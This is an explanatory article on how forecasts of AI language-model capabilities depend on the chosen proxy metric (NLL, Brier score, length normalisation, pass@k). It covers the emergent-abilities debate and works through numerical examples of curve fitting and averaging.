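# How much AI capability forecasts depend on the choice of continuous proxy metric

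## What a continuous proxy metric is and why forecasters use one

A continuous proxy metric is a score that changes gradually as artificial intelligence (AI) models grow, and that forecasters extrapolate in place of the score they ultimately care about, the target metric. The target metric is usually a pass-or-fail count. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, it may be accuracy (the share of test questions the model gets right) or the share of whole tasks it completes. Such counts are hard to extrapolate because they often stay near the level of guessing until models reach a certain size, and forecasters have no trend to extend while the score is flat. A continuous metric can change by small amounts on a single question, so it often starts to move much earlier. The standard example is the probability that a model gives to the right answer.

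Evaluators can compute many such scores from any one test, and two of them can lead to different forecasts for the same family of models because they are computed differently.

### From probabilities to scores

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, and it splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra". If it assigns a probability of 0.10 to "Can" and then 0.60 to "berra", the probability of the whole answer is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06.

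Products of many such probabilities quickly become tiny, so researchers usually take the logarithm and flip its sign. The result is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), here −ln 0.06, or about 2.81. Lower is better, and zero would mean a probability of 1. The average NLL per token over a large body of general text is the pretraining loss, which developers minimize during the main stage of training. They compute it on the training data or on a separate validation corpus.

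*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how multiple-choice questions are scored. The evaluator computes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each listed option as a continuation of the question and converts it back into a probability. Dividing each probability by the total for the listed options gives each option's share. The option with the largest share counts as the model's answer, so the model does not have to write one. The question scores 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise.

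An evaluator can report the number from any step in this process, so one question can have many scores. The table below gives their formulas, with an invented example. P(x) is the probability the model assigns to option x after the question, and c is the correct option. In the example, a smaller model assigns a probability of 0.06 to Canberra, 0.09 to Sydney, 0.03 to Melbourne and 0.02 to Perth. A larger model assigns exactly twice as much to each.

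| Score | Formula | Depends on the wrong options? | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if P(c) is the highest among the options, otherwise 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| NLL of the right answer (lower is better) | −ln P(c) | No | 2.81 | 2.12 |
| Bits per byte (lower is better) | −log₂ P(c) ÷ length of c in bytes | No | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Correct-answer probability | P(c) | No | 0.06 | 0.12 |
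| Choice-normalised probability | P(c) ÷ sum of P(x) over all options | Yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | sum over options of (truth − share)², where truth is 1 for c and 0 for the rest, and share is P(x) ÷ the sum over all options | Yes | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Margin | P(c) − highest P(x) among the wrong options | Yes, on the likeliest one | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Pretraining loss (lower is better) | average of −ln p(token) over general text | No, it involves no question | – | – |
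| pass@k | 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the chance that one attempt succeeds | No | 0.46 for k = 10, s = 0.06 | 0.72 for k = 10, s = 0.12 |
| Time horizon | the task length t at which the fitted success rate S(t) equals a stated level, such as 50% | No | – | – |

The larger model in this example has learned that the name of an Australian city should follow the question, but it is no better at choosing which one. Its correct-answer probability has doubled, its choice-normalised probability and Brier score are unchanged, and its margin is worse. Scores that leave out the wrong options can rise because a model produces the right kind of text, while scores that include them measure how well it distinguishes the correct option from the wrong ones. Accuracy depends only on that ability to distinguish.

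The bottom two rows suit tasks that aren't multiple-choice, where the model writes an answer or carries out a job and a checker marks it. The pass@k formula assumes that attempts are independent. To estimate the time horizon, evaluators record how long each task takes a skilled person and fit a curve of the model's success rate against that time.

Two studies can both report the probability of the right answer but measure different quantities, because they can treat answer length differently. A long answer has a lower probability than a short one simply because its probability is a product of more factors, so evaluators often divide by length. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) defines each of its probability scores in raw, per-token and per-character versions, and uses the per-character version by default. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) also divides by the number of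 characters when computing the average probability of the correct choice. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) avoids the issue by using options of equal token length.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a score to the size of a model, its training data or its training compute. Compute is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of training tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, that is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

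Forecasters took confidence in such curves from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. Their measurements showed that the loss on unseen text falls as a power law in parameters, data or compute, provided that the other two do not hold the model back. Each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. That is a small gain per doubling, but a regular one, and regularity is what an extrapolation needs. A common form of the curve is

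loss(C) = E + A / C^α

where C is compute, E is a floor that more compute does not remove, and A and α are constants that the analyst fits to small models.

Few people want to know a future model's loss for its own sake, so the analyst still has to get from there to the target metric. A two-stage forecast does this with a second curve. Magnusson and colleagues, for example, first predict the loss on a test's right answers from compute, and then convert loss to accuracy with an S-shaped function,

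accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(loss − m)))

whose four constants come from models already measured. A direct forecast fits accuracy to compute in one step. Either kind can undergo a backtest, in which the analyst makes the forecast from older or smaller models and scores it on newer or larger ones whose results are in.

Developers sometimes only need to know which of two training datasets will produce the better large model, which is less than a forecast, and they train small models on both to find out. Decision accuracy measures how well this works. It is the fraction of dataset pairs that have the same order with small models as with large ones.

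*Signal and Noise* (2025) tested switching from each benchmark's usual score to bits per byte, a smoother score (a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions). The switch raised decision accuracy at small scale on 90.0% of benchmarks. It lowered the error of scaling-law predictions on 73.3%, so a smoother score does not always improve those predictions. The gains were largest on tasks that small models could not do at all.

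### Abilities that appeared suddenly

Much of the current interest in continuous scores goes back to a dispute over whether abilities appear unpredictably as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of performance against scale, performance stays near the level of guessing until some threshold and then rises steeply, so extending the line from the small models would not have predicted the rise.

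"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of tasks on which performance rose sharply once models reached a certain scale. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when the 13-billion-parameter version scored much higher. Google's LaMDA models showed the same jump at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from law to mathematics, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than chance on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

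Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how flat scores can mislead forecasters. The largest GPT-3 model failed the test, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed without such a redesign, using 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, about eight times as much as GPT-3.

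Wei and colleagues examined whether the scoring method explained the sudden jumps in performance and found that it partly explained them. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they plotted the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the right answers next to the usual scores. The NLL improved steadily even among models whose usual scores were near chance. On the three multiple-choice tasks, they also plotted the probabilities of the wrong answers. The probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together at first and diverged only at the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply.

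They still did not think that metrics explained emergence. Their smooth curves did not show at what scale accuracy would rise. Many of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. Scores on three tasks that required written answers also jumped, even under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the wording of an answer with a reference text.

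### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the researcher's choice of metric creates the jump. They start from a loss per token that falls smoothly with the number of parameters N:

loss per token = (N / c)^α, with α negative

The probability p of getting a single token right is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose the answer has L tokens and counts only if every one of them is right. If errors are independent, then

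accuracy ≈ p^L

If a model gets each token right with probability p, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises its accuracy on a five-token answer from 3% to 33% to 77%. On a twenty-token answer, accuracy goes from practically zero to 1% to 36%. For the same models, the token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer, is roughly L(1 − p), where L is the answer's length in tokens. For the five-token answer it falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25, in proportion to the per-token error.

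Small test sets make the effect stronger. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will most likely score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability altogether.

For multiple-choice questions, the score depends on a threshold instead of a product. The probability of the right option can rise for a long time before it exceeds that of the most likely wrong option and the score changes from 0 to 1. The argument therefore covers, at least in principle, the classification tasks that Wei and colleagues had cited as a problem for it.

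Schaeffer and colleagues presented three lines of evidence. For arithmetic, they tested the four GPT-3 models then available, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but token edit distance, computed on the same outputs, improved smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance, and that accuracy fell with answer length at about the geometric rate that p^L implies. The agreement is good, but four models provide few points for distinguishing a smooth curve from one with a kink.

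They then examined BIG-Bench as a whole. By a numerical index of sharpness, at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Wei's hand-annotated list of emergent abilities included only 4 metrics, and 2 of them accounted for more than 92% of the cases: multiple-choice grade (accuracy on listed options) and exact string match. That share would be weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics anyway. A more direct check avoids this problem. When the researchers rescored LaMDA on tasks where it had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, using Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared.

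Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. As small networks that compress and rebuild photographs grow, their average error falls steadily. When the researchers instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, that share rose abruptly for some cutoffs. Networks that classify handwritten characters also showed a jump when the score required them to get several images in a row right. These results show that the choice of metric alone can create a jump, but the argument that it did so in language models rests on the arithmetic and BIG-Bench results.

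In simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE dropped steeply when the per-token error rose from 0.05 to 0.1. A score can therefore award partial credit and still change sharply, so the three tasks that jumped under these scores are weaker counterevidence than they first appear.

The paper's May 2023 preprint called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". The published version weakened this to "possibly responsible for some" and stated explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a bolder claim in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The paper didn't directly test that claim, because it explained curves that were already complete and never used smaller models to forecast the performance of a larger one.

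*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, repeats the core advice that researchers should try a continuous score before they claim that an ability is emergent.

### The all-or-nothing outcome

Jason Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that if you ask a chatbot for 15 + 23, you want 38 and nothing else. He wrote that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but credit for closeness would be arbitrary and would not help test whether the model can add. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) uses almost the same example to support the opposite view, noting that 376 seems a much more accurate answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Both intuitions are reasonable because they concern different uses of a score. Someone who relies on the sum needs it to be right, but measuring closeness is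 useful for tracking a model's progress towards adding.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, took the objection further in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak considers the sharp curve real because many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require every step in a chain to succeed. On this view, the p^L formula describes how such tasks work rather than a flaw in the measurement. He adds that people often do not know how to break a complex task into simpler predictable parts, especially before anyone or anything has solved it. An analyst might therefore predict a future model's loss exactly and still be unable to tell which new tasks it will solve.

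The best reply to Wei is that the mirage argument does not require anyone to prefer partial credit. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the argument as a claim about whether abilities are predictable, in which continuous metrics matter because they may make prediction possible. A forecaster can keep exact match as the target and use the smooth score only to predict it. Suppose the trend in per-token accuracy, p, points to 0.95 for the next model, and the answer has five tokens. The predicted exact-match accuracy is then p^L = 0.95^5, or about 77%, even if every model so far has scored near zero.

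Methodologists on both sides seem to agree with one part of this reply. Wei himself wrote that a smooth surrogate would be very significant if it let people predict the harder metric, though he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

In 2023 he called it an open question whether anyone could extrapolate a smooth score to a large model and then map it to exact-match performance.

The conversion also turns a modest error in the proxy into a large one in the target. If p turns out to be 0.90 instead of 0.95, accuracy on the five-token answer is 59% instead of 77%, and on a twenty-token answer it is 12% instead of 36%. The formula also assumes independence, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Barak's objection is harder to meet than Wei's, because the conversion needs a known link between the proxy and the target. The number of digits provides that link for addition,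 but nobody has an equivalent formula for a month of software work.

Other critics doubted that continuous metrics always produce smooth curves. Wei pointed to a large kink in the NLL itself on a task of transliterating phonetic symbols. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature still contains jumps even under continuous metrics. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) collects later studies that found more of them.

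### Which smooth metric?

Schaeffer and colleagues recommended continuous or linear metrics as "probably better" for people who want to predict how models will scale, but did not say which one to use. They used token edit distance for arithmetic and the Brier score for multiple choice, and in both cases they could already see the large models' results. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

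The range of candidates has grown since. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) run a model once over an expert's written solution and compute 80 proxy metrics from the probabilities it gives to each token. The metrics combine 10 basic quantities, such as the rank of the expert's token, with 8 ways of weighting the tokens. With all the results in hand, the researchers picked the single proxy that best ranked 18 existing models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. Its rank correlation with actual accuracy averaged 0.62 (1 would be a perfect ranking) and ranged from 0.43 on one benchmark to 0.81 on another. No proxy was best on every benchmark. Forecasting models that do not exist yet is harder than ranking existing ones. The choice of metric can create or remove a jump, yet a forecaster has to choose which smooth metric to extrapolate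 without seeing the results.

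## The mathematics: how the same answers yield different forecasts

Two forecasters can start from the same answers by the same models and still disagree about when a future model will reach a given level, for three separate reasons. They may fit differently shaped curves to the scores, average across questions differently, or use scores that depend on different parts of the model's output. Better curve fitting helps only with the first.

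### Scale and curve

Consider a task with ten steps, all of which a model must get right. The steps are independent and equally hard, and the NLL per step falls as a power law in training compute C:

NLL per step = (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.25)

As in the mirage argument, the probability of getting one step right is e^(−NLL), so the probability of completing the task is e^(−10 × NLL). A forecaster has measured three models, trained with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, and wants to know how much training compute a model needs to complete the task half the time. For simplicity, the measurements contain no noise.

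| Training compute (FLOP) | NLL per step | Step probability | Task success | Log-odds of task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.000 | 0.368 | 0.005% | −10.00 |
| 10²¹ | 0.562 | 0.570 | 0.36% | −5.62 |
| 10²² | 0.316 | 0.729 | 4.2% | −3.12 |
| Level that gives 50% success | 0.0693 | 0.933 | 50% | 0 |

The log-odds of a probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)), can take any value, so a line fitted to them never predicts a success rate below 0% or above 100%. The bottom row expresses one target on four scales. Success is 50% when 10 × NLL equals ln 2, so the NLL per step is 0.0693 and the step probability is e^(−0.0693), or 0.933.

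To find the true answer, we set the power law (C / 10²⁰)^(−0.25) equal to 0.0693, which gives C = 10²⁰ × 0.0693^(−4), or about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A forecaster who fits a power law to the three NLL values recovers this number exactly.

Now suppose that the forecaster instead draws a straight line through each score against the logarithm of compute. Let x be the number of factors of ten above 10²⁰ FLOP, so the three models sit at x = 0, 1 and 2. With this spacing, the least-squares line passes through the mean score at x = 1, and its slope is half the difference between the last score and the first. For NLL the mean is 0.626 and the slope is (0.316 − 1.000) / 2 = −0.342. The line reaches 0.0693 at

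x = 1 + (0.626 − 0.069) / 0.342 = 2.63

which is 10^22.63, or 4.3 × 10²² FLOP. The same calculation gives the other forecasts below. The last column shows how often a model of the forecast size would really complete the task.

| Score and curve | Mean | Slope | x at the target | Forecast (FLOP) | True success there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, power law | – | – | 4.64 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 50% |
| NLL, straight line | 0.626 | −0.342 | 2.63 | 4.3 × 10²² | 11% |
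| Log-odds of task success, straight line | −6.25 | 3.44 | 2.82 | 6.5 × 10²² | 14% |
| Step probability, straight line | 0.556 | 0.181 | 3.09 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 19% |
| Task success, straight line | 0.0153 | 0.0211 | 23.9 | about 10⁴⁴ | 100% |

Straight lines through the first three scores put the 50% mark between 35 and 100 times too low, while the line through task success puts it about nineteen orders of magnitude too high. NLL falls more and more slowly as it approaches zero, but a straight line keeps falling at the same rate, so it would reach zero at about 7 × 10²² FLOP and then imply probabilities above 1. Task success rises faster and faster at this stage, but it has barely started to rise, so its line is nearly flat.

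Checking the fit would not have alerted the forecaster to the error. The line through the step probabilities is within 0.015 of every point and accounts for 99.5% of the variance, but its forecast is 35 times too low.

All four scores here are one-to-one functions of each other, so any column of the first table is enough to calculate the rest. A forecaster who uses task success can therefore also reach the right answer by replacing the line with the curve e^(−10 × (C / C₀)^(−α)) and fitting the constants C₀ and α. Forecasts from such scores can differ only because of the curve chosen or the weight the fit gives to errors at each point.

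When measurements contain noise, the forecast depends on how the fit weights errors. Suppose an error raises the smallest model's NLL per step from 1.0 to 1.1. Fitting the power law by least squares on the logarithm of NLL then lowers the forecast from 4.3 × 10²⁴ to 2.6 × 10²⁴. Fitting the equivalent curve by least squares on task success leaves it at 4.3 × 10²⁴, because the error only changes the smallest model's success from 0.005% to 0.002%. But the fit to task success is more sensitive to error in the middle model's measurement. If that model's measured success is 0.46% instead of 0.36%, a difference of one attempt in a thousand, the forecast from task success rises to 7.2 × 10²⁴, while the forecast from log NLL moves only to 4.1 × 10²⁴. A forecaster who knows how noisy each measurement is can weight it accordingly, and the choice of scale then matters much less.

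Epidemiologists have met the same problem with real data. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) scored COVID-19 forecasts on the original counts and again after taking logarithms of forecasts and counts. The models' rankings changed. The log scale penalized models more for failing to predict the start of a wave and less for failing to predict the decline after a peak.

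Even with the right score, the shape of the curve can determine the forecast. Suppose the forecaster assumes a floor of 0.07 per step, like the constant E in the usual scaling law, and fits a power law to the remainder. The fitted values are 1.009, 0.553 and 0.319, all within 2% of the measurements. With this floor, however, task success can never exceed e^(−0.7), or 49.7%, so no amount of compute reaches the 50% target. From three slightly noisy points, the forecaster could not distinguish this curve from the one that reaches 50% at 4.3 × 10²⁴.

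Some evidence suggests that real models follow curves like those in the example. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the correct next token of a text is among a model's k most likely predictions. Across 24 models from four families, the negative logarithm of this rate fell as a power law in the number of parameters, as long as k was small. For success at N tokens in a row, this gives the same formula as the ten-step task, but with N steps, and it closely matched the paper's measurements. However, the paper tested runs of consecutive tokens in ordinary text, and agents that carry out long jobs may not follow the same formula.

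A multi-step reasoning task gives more mixed support. In *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025), 19 models answered multi-step questions in Korean. Average performance stayed near zero up to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then rose sharply. The researchers set aside the five best models and fitted a linear regression to the rest for each step. It correctly predicted the larger models' performance on every step except the last, even when the last step was a simple division. The researchers suggest that errors accumulate across steps. That would explain a jump in final-answer performance, but the ten-step formula predicts that the curve bends a little more with each added step, and a change that appears only at the last step looks more abrupt than that.

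### Averaging over questions

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so two metrics that always rank models the same way on a single question can rank them differently on the whole benchmark. For example, model X might assign the right answer a probability of 0.5 on each of two questions, while model Y assigns it 0.95 on one and 0.1 on the other.

| | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
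| Probabilities of the right answers | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.95 and 0.1 | – |
| NLLs | 0.69 and 0.69 | 0.05 and 2.30 | – |
| Mean NLL (lower is better) | 0.69 | 1.18 | X |
| Mean probability | 0.50 | 0.525 | Y |

If X were the smaller model of a family and Y the larger, mean probability would show slight progress with scale and mean NLL would show a clear decline.

This happens because averaging logarithms amounts to taking a geometric mean. Model Y's mean NLL of 1.18 corresponds to a probability of √(0.95 × 0.1), or 0.31, well below its ordinary average of 0.525. NLL also has no upper limit. If Y's weaker probability fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, its mean NLL would rise from 1.18 to 4.63, but its mean probability would fall only from 0.525 to 0.475. Mean NLL therefore depends mostly on the questions on which a model does worst, and a few of them can determine the trend.

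The same effect causes errors when a forecaster converts a proxy to a target. Suppose a benchmark has two ten-step tasks, and a future model will have an NLL per step of 0.01 on the easy one and 0.30 on the hard one. It will complete the easy task with probability e^(−0.1), or 90%, and the hard one with probability e^(−3), or 5%, for an average of 48%. A forecaster who correctly predicts the mean NLL per step, 0.155, and converts that mean to a success rate gets e^(−1.55), or 21%. This is less than half the true figure, even though the predicted mean and the formula for each task are exactly right.

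Averaging can even change the type of curve. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied models given many attempts at each problem. In the pass@k formula, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − s)^k, which shrinks exponentially. For large k, minus the logarithm of pass@k is almost equal to that chance, so it should shrink exponentially too. It did on each of the 128 mathematics problems they examined. But minus the logarithm of the average success rate across the whole set fell much more slowly, as a power law in k.

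The hardest problems cause the difference. Suppose a model solves three problems with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 per attempt. The chances that it fails all of its first 100 attempts are practically 0, 0.6% and 61%, respectively. The average failure rate is 20%, and nearly all of it comes from the third problem. With many problems, there is always a harder one that keeps the average failure rate from falling quickly. If single-attempt success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly 1 / (k + 1), which is close to a power law with exponent −1.

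Schaeffer and Kazdan's team proved a general version of this. For large k, the average follows a power law with exponent −b if (and, under mild conditions, only if) the share of problems with success rate s is proportional to s^(b−1) for s near zero. The exponent therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of problems as well as on the model. Removing the hardest problems from the test would change the exponent, and with it the forecast, even if the model stayed the same.

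*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a benchmark gives every question equal weight, so each level of difficulty counts in proportion to the number of questions at that level. If two models do equally well on easy questions but not on hard ones, their scores will be nearly the same on a test of mostly easy questions and far apart on a harder test.

No curve fitted to the averages can correct this, because many sets of question scores have the same average. A forecaster who still has the score for each question can avoid the problem by extrapolating each one separately, converting the results to the target metric, and then averaging. This requires more data per question, and the trend on a single question is usually noisier than the trend in an average.

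### What the wrong answers add

The scores in the ten-step example all depended on the same number. Many pairs of scores do not. Suppose that a four-option question gets these probabilities from a smaller and a larger model, with the right answer first:

| | Smaller model | Larger model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the options | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.06, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01 | – |
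| NLL of the right answer | 3.91 | 2.81 | Better |
| Choice-normalised probability | 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40 | 0.06 / 0.16 = 0.375 | Worse |
| Brier score | 0.48 | 0.60 | Worse |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | Worse |

The smaller model's Brier score is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The larger model's shares are 0.375, 0.4375, 0.125 and 0.0625, so its score is 0.625² + 0.4375² + 0.125² + 0.0625² = 0.60. The larger model gives three times as much probability to the right answer, but seven times as much to one of the wrong answers.

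Even a perfect forecast of the NLL would not show whether the next model gets the question right. An NLL of 2.81 means that the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.06. The model is wrong if another answer has a probability of 0.07, but right if every other answer has a probability of 0.01. So no formula can convert this NLL alone into accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues, in their study of multiple-choice scoring, give a similar example in which a model puts a probability of 0.4 on the right answer to a four-option question. If the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong options, the model answers correctly and its Brier score is 0.48. If it is all on one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly and its Brier score is 0.72. A correct choice is guaranteed only when the right answer has a probability above 0.5 (an NLL below 0.69), because no other option can then exceed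 it. Proxy metrics are most useful when models are still far from that probability.

Such fluctuations do not cancel out over a large benchmark, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, because accuracy is not a linear function of the probabilities. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.06 on every question, and the strongest rival has 0.03 on half of the questions and 0.07 on the other half. The rival's average is 0.05, which is lower than 0.06 and suggests that the model is always right, but the model's accuracy is 50%. To predict accuracy, the forecaster needs to know how the rivals' probabilities vary from question to question, and researchers have measured large variation in existing models.

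In the theory of forecast evaluation, a score is local if it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. NLL, which statisticians call the logarithmic score, is local and the Brier score is not. Both are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that, with more than two options, the logarithmic score is essentially the only strictly proper score that is also local.

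Strict properness guarantees that a perfect forecaster comes first, but it barely constrains the order of imperfect ones. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives an example in which outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster predicts a bell curve that is too wide, with standard deviation σ, and the other predicts one that is too narrow, with standard deviation 1/σ. The wide forecast does better on the logarithmic score. The narrow one does better on the continuous ranked probability score, a relative of the Brier score that is popular in weather forecasting. The two tie on the spherical score, which is also strictly proper. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) likewise concludes that strictly proper scores do not provide a universally acceptable ranking.

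Du recommends that evaluators always include the logarithmic score, partly because it seems unreasonable to judge a forecast by the probabilities of things that didn't happen. This is a good argument for weather forecasts, but a weaker one for proxy metrics, because they are used to predict accuracy, which also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The logarithmic score uses only the probability of the correct option, so it leaves out some of the information the forecaster needs.

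Rank-based scores also carry information that NLL lacks. In an example from Yue and colleagues, a correct token with a probability of 0.28 may be the model's first choice or may rank below two wrong tokens. A small change in the definition of their measure also alters its trend. When they counted only the model's first choice, the power-law exponent was below 0.1, so halving the negative logarithm of the rate would take over a thousand times as many parameters. When they counted the top 100 choices, the exponent was close to 0.2, and about 32 times as many would be enough. However, the exponents for the first-choice score and ordinary NLL were very close. Scores with different information can still have similar trends, at least when researchers average them over a large body of general text.

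### Dividing by length

Evaluators often adjust for length before they compare options, and the adjustment can reverse a trend. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) notes that without it, a model may often choose an option simply because it is the shortest. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used evaluation program, describes the main remedies in *multiple choice normalization*. An evaluator can divide an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens or bytes (in plain English text, the number of bytes equals the number of characters), or subtract the log-probability the answer has without the question. The subtraction, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), shows how much the question raised the answer's log-probability.

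Suppose the right option has 20 characters and four tokens, and the only wrong option has five characters and one token. A smaller model assigns them log-probabilities of −6 and −4, respectively, and a larger model assigns them −4 and −3. Without the question, both models assign them −12 and −8. The right option's share is e^(its score) divided by the sum of e^(score) over both options.

| Adjustment | Smaller model (right, wrong) | Larger model (right, wrong) | Share of the right option | Trend |
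|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6, −4 | −4, −3 | 0.12 → 0.27 | Better |
| Per token | −1.5, −4 | −1, −3 | 0.92 → 0.88 | Worse |
| Per character | −0.30, −0.80 | −0.20, −0.60 | 0.62 → 0.60 | Worse |
| PMI | 6, 4 | 8, 5 | 0.88 → 0.95 | Better |

Both models get the question wrong without an adjustment and right with any of the three adjustments. Given the same outputs, two rules show improvement with scale and two show decline.

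Length adds new information only when an evaluator compares options. For the right answer to a single question, dividing by length is harmless because the length is the same for every model. The exception is length measured in tokens, because models split text differently. In the earlier example, a model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.06 over two tokens, an NLL of 1.41 per token. A model that gives the word the same probability as one token has an NLL of 2.81 per token. EleutherAI's program leaves out per-token scores for this reason.

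It is not clear which adjustment is right. In *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, Oostermeijer (2026) found that dividing by length often overcorrects, so that models favour long answers instead of short ones. He proposes a Bayesian rule based on an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be, which showed less length bias than either standard method. In practice, the choice is largely a matter of convention. GPT-3's developers used PMI for three benchmarks and per-token scores for most others, and according to EleutherAI the only reason they gave was that it improved performance. The proposed standard *OLMES* (2024) prescribes the per-character rule for several benchmarks. It treats adjustment as unnecessary when the only answers are "yes" and "no", but some models score slightly higher on such a test with the per-character rule, because "yes" is one letter longer.

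Together, small choices of this kind can largely reverse a ranking. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) ranked six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data, using two reasonable evaluation setups. The rank correlation was −0.6, which for six models means that 12 of the 15 pairs swapped order. The model that came first in one setup came last in the other. One setup used accuracy without length adjustment and the other used correct-answer probability per character, but they also differed in how they presented the questions, rescaled the scores and averaged them. The result therefore reflects all these differences combined and doesn't isolate the effect of the metric.

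### When two metrics are interchangeable

Two metrics are fully interchangeable if one is a linear function of the other, with the same constants on every question. This is true of NLL in natural logarithms and NLL in bits, and of accuracy and error rate. Averages and straight-line fits can then be converted exactly from one metric to the other. Bits per byte and NLL meet this condition only if all the right answers have the same length. Otherwise bits per byte gives less weight to questions with long answers.

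If one metric is a one-to-one but curved function of the other, both still put models in the same order on any single question. Converting log-probabilities into probabilities therefore leaves rank correlations with compute unchanged. Some quantities that developers care about also stay the same. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) considers how a developer should divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. The division that minimises the loss also minimises any strictly increasing function of the loss. For a standard form of the loss curve, the best model size therefore grows with compute at the same rate whether the developer uses the loss or any such function of it.

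Claims about which of two model families improves faster are less safe. Suppose family P raises its probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.20 and family Q from 0.40 to 0.60. Q gained twice as much as P in probability, but P gained more in NLL, 0.69 against 0.41. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains the general rule from measurement theory, using experiments with babies. If the lines of two groups do not cross, some rescaling will make their gains equal, but no rescaling can remove a crossing, because rescaling preserves order. Geneticists use the same distinction. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, the clearest effect that survives every change of scale is a gene that raises a trait in one environment and lowers it in another. A forecaster can therefore trust that a finding that one family overtakes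 another on a given question will hold under any one-to-one rescaling, but a finding that the gap between them is widening may not.

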